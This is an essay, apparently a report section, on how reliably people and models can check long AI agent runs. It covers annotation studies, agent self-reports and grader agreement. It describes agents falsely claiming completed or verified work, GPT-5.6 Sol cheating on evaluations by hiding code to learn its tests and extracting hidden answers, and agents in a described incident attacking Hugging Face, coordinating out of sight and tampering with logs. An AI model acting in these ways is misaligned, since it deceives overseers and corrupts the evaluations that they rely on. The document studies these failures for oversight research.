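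Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured how much work it takes to find the error in a failed run's log. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 logs of failed runs in which several agents worked together on questions that mostly required web research. Three experts looked for the decisive error in each log, defined as the earliest step that would have turned failure into success if the agent had got it right. They had to imagine how the rest of the run would have gone, and sometimes visit the websites the agent had used to see whether the information was there.

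The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labeling the logs, or about 27 minutes per log. Most logs had no more than ten steps, though the longest had 130. Even so, the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they discussed those until everyone agreed. They had an advantage over an ordinary reviewer because they knew that every run had failed.

In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked every error in 148 trajectories and found an average of 5.7 per trajectory. A first pass took 30 minutes for a web research run and 40 minutes for a software run. Four rounds of checking by machine learning researchers brought the totals to 110 and 120 minutes, respectively. The annotators did not verify anything outside the trajectory, such as whether a web page contained what the agent reported, and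 doing so would have taken longer.

The checkers changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of the logged calls to a model or tool, which Deshpande and colleagues see as high agreement. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the checkers were revising existing labels instead of labeling the calls from scratch, and most calls contained no error to disagree about. In the software runs, only 19% of calls contained an error.

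The 2026 study by Rahman, Kim and colleagues, which takes some of its runs from TRAIL, tests agreement better because its two annotators worked separately. Their kappa was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step contained the first one. Two people would rarely pick the same step by chance, so a kappa of 0.73 means they chose the same step in roughly three runs out of four. That figure may be somewhat inflated because, for at least the biology runs, the annotators could see the correct answer and a language model's suggestions, which could have drawn both of them to the same step.

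In about 43% of the failed runs there was no single decisive step to find, because the failure built up gradually.

An engineer who only has to accept or reject the work doesn't need to find the exact step, so these times may overstate how long she needs. But she also doesn't know whether there is an error to find. Reading the 240 steps of the billing migration would take about five hours at the pace of the first pass on TRAIL's software runs, which averaged 33 logged calls. Doing the whole job herself would have taken a day. The five-hour estimate assumes that reading time grows in proportion to length, but it could grow faster if later steps depend on earlier ones.

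### A record too large to read

Sometimes nobody can read the whole record. This happened in July 2026, after agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to July 11 to 13. Hugging Face first made the attack public on July 16, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its own agents had likely been responsible.

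Three outside investigators then spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Two were from METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They state in their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200 from July 7 to 13. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but shared a message board that OpenAI had not approved. They posted more than 70,000 messages there, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a second-hand account.

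If all three investigators had read for ten hours a day over the six days, they would have had about nine seconds per message and no time for the agents' own trajectories. Annotators needed half an hour per trajectory for much shorter runs, and at that rate one person would need 15 working weeks to read 1,200 trajectories. So the investigators had AI models help them. According to a thread apparently written by one of the investigators and reposted by The Code, a newsletter, the team mapped out the overall story and got "a pretty good aggregate understanding" of how the agents had reasoned on some important topics, such as whether they knew that their behaviour was unwanted. The writer had no strong reason to think that the models helping them would sabotage the investigation, but added that such oversight "looks like it is going to get harder".

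Models can plausibly support a broad account of this kind even though they read individual runs poorly. When Rahman, Kim and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a failed run, the best score was 27% for software runs and 32% for terminal runs. The models were often close, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, usually picked the wrong step in a given log, but across all the logs from one system it correctly identified the agent that most often caused the failure. Scattered errors matter a great deal when an engineer has to accept or reject one particular run, but less when the question is what generally happened.

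The Decoder reports that METR has acknowledged that a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months. But more time would not solve every problem with the record. Greenblatt writes that the agents tried to tamper with logs while working out how to deceive the system that scored them, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were "spoofed". If that figure is right, some records did not show what had happened, and the investigators could only discover this by comparing them with evidence the agents could not alter.

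## Do reviewers notice when an agent's own report is false?

Evaluators who don't have time to read the trajectory rely on the agent's final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 such reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. No experiment seems to have measured how often people notice such claims in reports on runs of several hours. In studies of shorter tasks, people missed many wrong answers, but those studies didn't test false reports separately.

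### Four ways a report can mislead

A report can mislead through an honest mistake, an omission, a claim the agent never checked, or a statement that conflicts with the agent's own record. The closing message in this invented continuation of the billing example contains one of each.

| Kind | What the agent writes | What happened | What the engineer would have to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | "I compared last year's invoices and found no differences." | The comparison printed "0 differences", but a bug made the script load the new code twice. | The comparison script |
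| Omission | An accurate list of changes to the billing code | The agent also switched off the reminder job. | The full list of commands, or the scheduler |
| Claim without evidence | "Refunds work with the new provider." | The agent never tried a refund. | The tool calls, to see whether any of them tests a refund |
| Conflict with the record | "All 212 tests pass, and I didn't edit any of them." | A test failed at step 131, and the agent changed the amount it expected. | The failed test and the edit that followed |

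If the agent writes that it edited no tests, the engineer can search the log for changes to test files, which is quick even in a very long run. The refund claim takes a little more work to check because she has to make sure that no refund test exists. The omission is harder still to find because she can't learn from the report what to search for, and she may have to go through every command to find the reminder job. She can't find the honest mistake by reading the log, which does contain the line "0 differences", so she has to open the script or repeat the comparison.

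An unsupported claim may still be true. Refunds might work with the new provider, even though the agent had no grounds for saying so. Researchers who count unsupported claims as misreporting will get a higher rate than those who count only claims that the record contradicts.

Real cases don't always fit into one row. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent ran a code checker and kept only the output line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." The checker can print that line even when it has found problems, and a later run did find a formatting error. The agent may have misread the line, or it may have claimed more than it knew. Either way, a reviewer should look at the checker's full output.

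### How often agents misreport their work

Yang and colleagues sampled one report per session from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool calls that came before it, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the records established. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

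Of the 162 reports with an unfaithful claim, 100 had more than one. The paper's figures imply that about one in five individual claims was unfaithful, so the problem was concentrated in a minority of reports. Yang and colleagues don't split the 37% by model, and it may be too low, because claims they couldn't resolve did not count as unfaithful. The logs came from developers who chose to share them, and the researchers warn against treating the figure as a rate for all such sessions. They don't report how long the tasks would take a person.

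To see what kinds of claims go wrong, they examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing a lot of real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. An evaluator could not have caught this mistake by rerunning the tests, because they would still have passed.

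Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used a narrower definition that a program could largely check. They gave twelve models five review jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each job involved 100 to 519 files, and they asked the agent in the prompt to report how it had scoped its review. A program then checked which files the agent had opened, leniently counting a file as covered if a single line found only in that file had appeared in a tool's output. Claude Opus 4.8 read each delivered report alongside the list of files and judged what the agent had told the user about its coverage.

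The table gives results for five of the models and for all twelve together.

| Model | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention a gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| All twelve models (1,140 runs) | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

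Smyth and colleagues call the runs in the last two columns "misleading", and these make up 55% of all runs. The 36% is the firmer number, because claiming to have read an unopened file is less open to interpretation than failing to mention a gap. An agent can sensibly review a large project by searching for likely problems instead of opening every file, although the prompt did ask for the scope of the review.

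Models differ a lot in how they report the gap. Grok 4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, whereas Claude Opus 5 either admitted it or falsely claimed a full review. A reviewer used to checking one model's explicit claims could miss another model's omissions.

These rates come from demanding tasks that the researchers had tuned. The researchers say simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the 55% shouldn't be read as a rate for ordinary work. They also don't report how long the tasks would take a person, though reading the largest code collection, with 11,477 scored lines, would plausibly take hours.

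The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but they had warned the reader. A few agents approved a flawed proof after reading it, which a count of opened files would not catch. They restated the faulty step in its correct form without flagging the change, and wrote that they had checked the argument line by line.

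In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents and forbade the rest from doing so. Delegation made incomplete reviews rarer, but a larger share of them were misleading (94%, up from 81%). They conclude that delegation doesn't improve honesty. However, the share of all runs with misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31%, which matters to a user because she cares about all the reports she receives.

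*AgentSWE* (2026) had agents build or improve other agents, and counted a final report as unsupported only if the records contradicted it. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed to have completed the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. The sample is small, so the true rate of conflict for such reports could be as high as 13%, but the result suggests that an admission of failure is more believable than a claim of success.

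A run can pass and still come with a false report. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested models on about a hundred tasks and confirmed from 17 false completion claims for Anthropic's Opus to 55 for its Sonnet. Every model made some of these claims in runs that passed in full, and Rahman, Kim and colleagues likewise found fabricated success in runs that a benchmark had scored as solved. The Trust Layer study calls a claim "hard" if the agent reports work as verified despite a concrete defect, and "soft" if the agent overclaims but there is no evidence of such a defect. About half of Sonnet's false claims were soft, while those of the other models were mostly hard. Software and a language model counted the claims, and human annotators checked a sample of 40 from GPT-Sol, an OpenAI model. The annotators agreed on the severity of 36 of them (90%), which is only slightly above the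 86% or so expected by chance, since 38 of the 40 were hard.

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo and colleagues deliberately gave agents tasks with broken tools or missing files, and a language model judged whether the agents disclosed the failure. An agent that made up data still counted as honest if it told the user it had done so. This is a useful test of disclosure, but results from impossible tasks don't show how often agents misreport tasks they could complete.

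AI companies also track false reports by agents. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards, which report tests of its models, score "false completion claims" by the Claude 5 models. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. Smyth and colleagues quote no rates from either company, but they cite Tang and colleagues' analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reports made up 23% of episodes of misalignment. The 23% is a share of the problems that developers raised, so it leaves out any false report that the developer believed.

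### When cheating looks like success: GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating poses a similar problem for people who measure agents. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

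According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR tested GPT-5.6 on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR used the results to estimate the model's 50% time horizon in three ways. This horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
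|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The way evaluators count cheating can change the result a lot. Suppose an agent attempts a long task 100 times, solving it properly 40 times, passing by cheating 30 times and failing 30 times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the evaluator discards the cheating runs. The first rate is below 50%, so the task counts as too long for the agent, while the other two rates put it within reach. When the rate stays above 50% on many of the longest tasks, the fitted curve may not drop to 50% until far beyond the lengths that anyone tested. METR also found that discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several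 informative long tasks, which helps explain the huge interval around 71 hours.

To score such a run, someone has to look at how the agent got its answer, because an answer copied from hidden source code may be identical to one the agent worked out, and an automatic scorer would pass both. In this evaluation, METR had its usual human review of flagged runs and also had access to the model's raw reasoning text, where a model may write down what it intends to do. METR's post gives examples of the cheating but doesn't explain how its staff found each case or estimate how many they missed.

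If the reviewers missed some cheating, those runs would count as successes and the 11.3-hour figure would be too high. If they wrongly flagged honest runs, it would be too low. The figure could also understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, but based on other evidence it doubts that the model is far more capable than its rivals.

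An agent could cheat without making a false report, by using a forbidden shortcut and saying so. But if it reports only that it solved the task, it omits the shortcut, and a reader who trusts the report will make the same error as an automatic scorer that misses the cheating.

### What is known about people

The studies of misreporting above didn't measure whether people notice false reports. To do that, researchers would have to give people a mix of true and false reports and record both the false ones they caught and the true ones they wrongly challenged. Smyth and colleagues had no human readers. Yang and colleagues' annotators decided what was false, so the study can't show how often the annotators were wrong. They also went through each report claim by claim, which an ordinary user wouldn't do.

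Yang and colleagues describe many users who caught a false claim, but they found those cases by looking for users who had objected. In several of them, the user noticed because the software still didn't work. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real service and reported that it "should start normally", but the user's next attempt hung. Another reported that it had fixed some missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. Faults like these show up at once, but a wrong divisor that affects July's invoices might not show up for months, and the collection could not include it unless someone had objected.

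Surveys can also miss false reports that people believed. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users read short descriptions of agent failures and rated how serious each one was and how easy it would be to notice. Agents misreporting their own actions was among the failures they rated as relatively serious and hard to notice. Users who had experienced a failure tended to rate it as easier to notice than those who hadn't. That could reflect their experience, but people can report only the failures they noticed, so those who had believed a false report would answer as if it had never happened to them.

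The closest measured result comes from the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which twelve people judged whether an agent's answers to short web tasks were right. With an ordinary record of the agent's work, they marked 54% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right answers as wrong. These rates don't measure how often people notice false reports, because an agent can give a wrong answer and describe its work accurately, or give a right answer and claim to have confirmed it with a check it never ran.

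*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment with more relevant materials. Eight machine learning researchers looked for errors planted in a research paper written by an agent. Four had only the paper and the code, and weren't allowed to use AI. The other four also had saved stages of the agent's work and AI agents to help audit it. With four people per group, only a very large difference between the groups would stand out from differences between individuals. Everyone received the same corrupted paper, so the experiment can't show how often reviewers would report errors in an error-free one. The planted errors might also be easier or harder to catch than the false claims that agents make on their own.

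In *LH-Deception* (2025), one expert spent three hours checking a single simulated run of 16 rounds for deception and disagreed with a language model's verdict on one round. The agent had cited a source for a measure and then proposed a threshold that wasn't in that source. The model classified this as falsification, but the expert considered it a harmless suggestion. Even after careful reading, whether a verdict like this is a false alarm can depend on where someone draws the line between a proposal and a claim about a source.

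Tests with AI models suggest that a reviewer with the full record and a reason to look may still miss false claims. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the records behind them and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those that human annotators had marked and wrongly flagged about 4% of the faithful ones. When they had it go through each claim with a guide to common kinds of misreporting, it found 87% and wrongly flagged about 2%. People may do better because they might know, for example, that a pull request was supposed to go to a different repository, or worse because they get tired and skip steps. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, which is a reason to doubt that they would check afterwards whether the agent had followed it.

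The share of reports that are false is therefore a poor measure of how often reviewers are deceived. Suppose reviewers read 100 reports, of which 37 contain an unfaithful claim. They would be misled about 7 times if they noticed the problem in 80% of those reports, and about 30 times if they noticed it in 20%. If they also wrongly challenged 10% of the 63 sound reports, they would start about six needless investigations. Some unnoticed claims, such as a wrong count of to-do items, would do little harm, but others would lead someone to release software without the reported fix.

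Reviewers could be less likely to notice a false report about multi-hour work than about a short task, because a report of the same length leaves out more of the work. Higher stakes might offset this by making people check more carefully.

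## How reliable are experts when they judge finished work?

Most of the reviewers described so far were checking unfamiliar work, often within minutes. Experts who know the field and take longer find faults that automated tests miss, but they often disagree with each other. In a March 2026 study by METR, software maintainers rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had once accepted. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals graded work that takes several hours, and two graders of the same work reached 71% agreement on a measure where guessing would score a little over 50%.

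### Maintainers and code that had passed its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent gets a project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a change, called a patch, which an automated grader tests. METR wanted to know how many passing patches would satisfy a maintainer, the person who decides what goes into a project. It recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems.

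The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by agents built on five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025. According to METR's counts for each model, 265 had passed the tests. METR used the 31 that had failed as a side check. Human patches for these problems changed only about 17 lines on average, and the benchmark's time estimates come in bands such as 15 minutes to an hour, so the results provide little direct evidence about multi-hour runs.

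METR asked the maintainers to review each patch as they normally would and either accept it or request changes. The maintainers didn't have their projects' usual automated checks, but METR told them that the patches had passed tests. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch, although they may have guessed from the style.

A low acceptance rate could just mean that maintainers are strict, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR then divided each model's score by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of problems received a corrected score of 50%. On average, the models' scores were 34.9 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader, or 24.2 points lower after the correction.

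The agents' figures in this table follow from METR's averages across the five models.

| | Agents' patches that passed the tests | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | about 39% | 68% |
| Rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable | about 59% | about 85% |

METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches, even after the correction. Its averages imply that about 61% would not be merged before the correction and 42% after it. The correction divides the 39% merge rate by 68%, which raises it to about 58%.

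Correcting the acceptance rate by dividing it by 68% assumes a false rejection rate of 32% and a false approval rate of zero. If the maintainers also accepted one in five bad patches, then by the earlier formula, an acceptance rate of 39% would mean that only about 40% of the agents' patches were good enough, instead of 58%. METR had no way to measure the false approval rate. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected acceptance rate anywhere from 49% to 72%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

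The 68% also doesn't show how often a maintainer would contradict herself. Other people with different standards may have first merged those patches, and whoever merged them had automated checks to help. The maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so the disagreement was mostly about finishing touches.

METR doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Newer models may also do better.

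### Wrong work and unwelcome work

A maintainer can reject work that contains no error. In the billing migration, she would reject the wrong divisor because it would make customers' invoices wrong. She might also reject a version that calculates every invoice correctly but repeats the new provider's settings in forty files, because changing providers again would take weeks.

METR asked the maintainers for their main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant that the patch didn't fix the problem or had bugs, "breaks other code" meant that it damaged something else, and "code quality" covered verbose code and code that ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches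 that would previously have failed the tests fell short only on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

The progress ratings in the table roughly show how serious the problems were. About a fifth of the agents' passing patches were rejected by maintainers but close to acceptable, and about two fifths were rejected and further away. A patch that is close to acceptable can still be wrong, since a bug may take only one character to fix.

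Estimates of what agents can do depend heavily on the standard used to judge their work. METR calculated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' verdicts. Both numbers are rough because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths. The 8-minute estimate also uses the uncorrected verdicts, and 50% is a demanding threshold when maintainers accept only 68% of human patches.

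Outside such experiments, rejection is an even poorer sign of error. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, sampled 306 of the 1,497 agent-written fixes in their dataset that projects had closed without merging. Projects closed only 17 of them because the fix was incorrect and 53 because of inactivity, while 151 had no clear reason. Two of the researchers labelled the reasons separately and disagreed on 93 cases (Cohen's kappa 0.605). Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, examined 30 unmerged changes by agents and found that ten failed to merge because of design disagreements, seven because the solution was incomplete, and two because the code was incorrect or failed checks. They also report that projects merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent-written changes, but that isn't an estimate of how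 many were correct.

### Professionals comparing several hours of work

OpenAI's GDPval covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. Experts graded work on a subset of 220 tasks. The paper's text gives an average of about seven hours per task, but one of its tables gives an average of 9.5 hours and a median of five. The professionals who wrote the tasks estimated these times, and other experts checked them. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports a median of 2.34 hours for GDPval, using newer estimates from the data company Snorkel AI. Even by that estimate, the tasks take much longer than the work reviewers judged in most controlled studies.

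Each grader worked in the relevant occupation and was given the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables to rank. A comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because some models' outputs had recognisable features. For example, Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score *H* of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if she preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is the average of

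1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|.

A pair of graders scores 1 if they make the same choice, 0 if they make opposite choices, and 0.5 if one calls a tie and the other has a preference. The professionals averaged 70.8%, well short of consensus. Coin tosses would have averaged 50%, and random picks from the three options would have averaged 56%. The graders agreed most about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a human's, so they may agree less as models improve.

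Patwardhan and colleagues also asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was when it had lost to a human's. In about 23% of the ratings, the experts judged the model's work to be better. This may understate the disagreement, because the answer options revealed that the original grader had preferred the human's work. Experts rated the model's work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and "acceptable but subpar" roughly half the time. Losing a comparison is therefore weak evidence that work is unusable. Winning one doesn't show that work is free of errors either, since the other deliverable may be worse.

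Presentation also influenced the graders. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work more rigorously, mainly for layout and formatting, its win rate rose by five points. The Decoder (2025) points out that models' advantage in some file formats disappeared when the deliverable was plain text. Professionals are right to consider layout because clients care about it, but a single preference doesn't show how heavily they weighed it against the numbers.

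The graders had fairly clear standards. They rated 89% of the requests as well specified, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks as well defined and relatively self-contained. Experts would probably agree less about a project whose goals had changed partway through. Patwardhan and colleagues break down models' win rates by task length but don't do the same for the graders' agreement, so we can't tell from GDPval whether experts agree less about longer work.

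Successors to GDPval from 2026 haven't filled that gap. *Joules-to-GDP* introduces 83 more tasks with a median length of four hours, but reports results only for the original 220. OpenAI has an internal GDPval v2 with longer assignments in consulting, finance and design, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The article reports the models' scores but not who graded the work or how often graders agreed. Systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* describes another version, by the company Artificial Analysis, that uses a panel of three AI models as judges.

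### Authors judging answers to their own question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to review papers that AI agents had written on the exact questions those researchers had spent months studying. The questions were the central ones from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that analyses tables meets data unlike what it was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model usage to write a paper on each question. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their confidence in these reviews at 4 and 5 out of 5.

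In the second paper, the agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could be used. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had already raised a similar objection with the agent. In both projects, the AI reviewers raised many of the same problems as the human experts, but the experts were better at recognising which faults were fatal. The AI reviewers listed these problems among many minor complaints and mostly returned a "weak reject".

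The authors who judged the papers knew that an AI had written them, and may have favoured their own approach to the question. They judged only two papers, both poor. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything. The same is true of the human experts, who had no good paper to accept. The rejections have some independent support, since both papers broke the conference's page limit, which anyone could check.

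Ordinary blind review would avoid some of these biases, but it is very inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. These figures are compatible. Suppose each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers, and they agree on 12 of those. Each has then rejected 12 of the 24 papers the other accepted, so they disagree on 24 of the 100. Committees that each picked 24 papers at random would disagree on about 36.

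### Faults in the answer key

To test how well evaluators judge work, researchers must either plant faults in it themselves or rely on a better evaluator to identify the faults, and that evaluator can also be wrong.

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to provide a reliable answer key. It had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults got through this review. The company audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they flagged. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

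In 49 of those, the tests required details that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function by a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the tests covered behaviour that nobody had asked for. For example, one description mentioned only one of the three bugs its tests covered.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model kept failing. Unfair tests are one reason a model might keep failing, so this rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 problems make up 16% of all 500. If the auditors' verdicts are right, 16% is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. It is still higher than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated.

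Choosing problems this way also makes it harder to find tests that are too lenient, because models tend to pass those. METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had passed and found some that didn't fix the problem. Together, the two studies found some tests that were too strict and others that were too lenient. In a side check of 27 problems, METR found only one where a valid patch had failed the tests, but it hadn't chosen the problems at random, and a patch that fails an unfair test can also be wrong.

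The engineers in the audit probably had an easier job than the three experts in 2024. Someone reading a test can easily miss that it rejects a valid solution she hasn't thought of, but a model's repeated failures give her a reason to look for such a solution.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark it had recommended. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these, a researcher made the final decision and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Five engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and their review put the number of broken tasks at 249 (34.1%). Both percentages assume that the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag are sound. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

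The engineers named tests that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Someone would have to examine the tasks again more carefully to find out which review was more accurate, and a critic could question that verdict too.

### How accurate can an evaluator be shown to be?

Expertise seems most useful when the standard isn't written down. The maintainers knew what their projects would tolerate, and the researchers who wrote the NeurIPS papers knew which weaknesses mattered. An expert can also give reasons for a rejection that others can check, such as an input that breaks the code. An approval is much harder to check. None of these studies measured how many faults the experts missed, so they don't show that experts have a low false approval rate. The best evidence that skill helps is still the tentative correlation in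 *Looks Fine to Me*.

Disagreement between experts also limits what anyone can prove about an evaluator. Suppose that one of two deliverables really is better, and that each grader picks it with probability *p*, independently of the other and without ties. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

For this to equal 71%, *p* has to be about 82%. A perfect evaluator would then match a single grader only 82% of the time, and the grader's errors would make her appear wrong in the other 18% of cases.

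OpenAI trained an AI grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, five points below the experts' agreement with each other. Under the same calculation and assumptions as above, the grader would pick the better work about 75% of the time, seven points below a human expert. The gap looks smaller when measured by agreement because the experts' own verdicts are noisy.

Researchers can get more accurate judgments by using more graders. If each is right 82% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three will be right about 91% of the time, and the majority of five about 96%. But experts with similar training may overlook the same thing, as the three reviewers of a SWE-bench problem sometimes did, and then a majority vote doesn't help. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since two reviewers who approve everything will always agree. Some questions,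 such as whether a patch is tidy enough to merge, may have no single right answer. In that case, maintainers who disagree are applying different standards, and asking more of them would show which view is more common but not that either is mistaken.

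## Why would training on human approval reward work that only looks right?

Training on human approval rewards wrong work whenever an evaluator approves it, so a model can get more reward either by being right more often or by making mistakes that evaluators are less likely to notice.

In an early example, people compared short videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object, and training favoured the behaviour they preferred. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot placed its hand between the camera and the object instead of grasping it, so that it only appeared to succeed. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth. They could do this because somebody had noticed the problem and understood what information the evaluators lacked.

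### Correctness, approval and the score used in training

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used an early version of RLHF in which a person picks the better of two clips, each one to two seconds long. The model that predicts these choices, called the reward predictor, gives each clip a score. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is

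e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*).

When two clips have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer either one is 50%. A clip that leads by two points has an 88% chance of being preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the predictor scored the rest. The predictor learns from people's choices, so if they consistently prefer clips in which the hand blocks the view of the object, it will score those clips highly too.

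*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The last column shows what each one meant in the paper's programming task.

| Reward | What it measures | In the programming task |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness, R\* | What the developers actually want | The program passes all the supplied tests, 34 on average |
| Human verdict, R^human | What an evaluator with limited time approves | A student judges the program within ten minutes |
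| Proxy reward, R^train | A cheap automatic stand-in for the human verdict | The program passes the two simplest tests |

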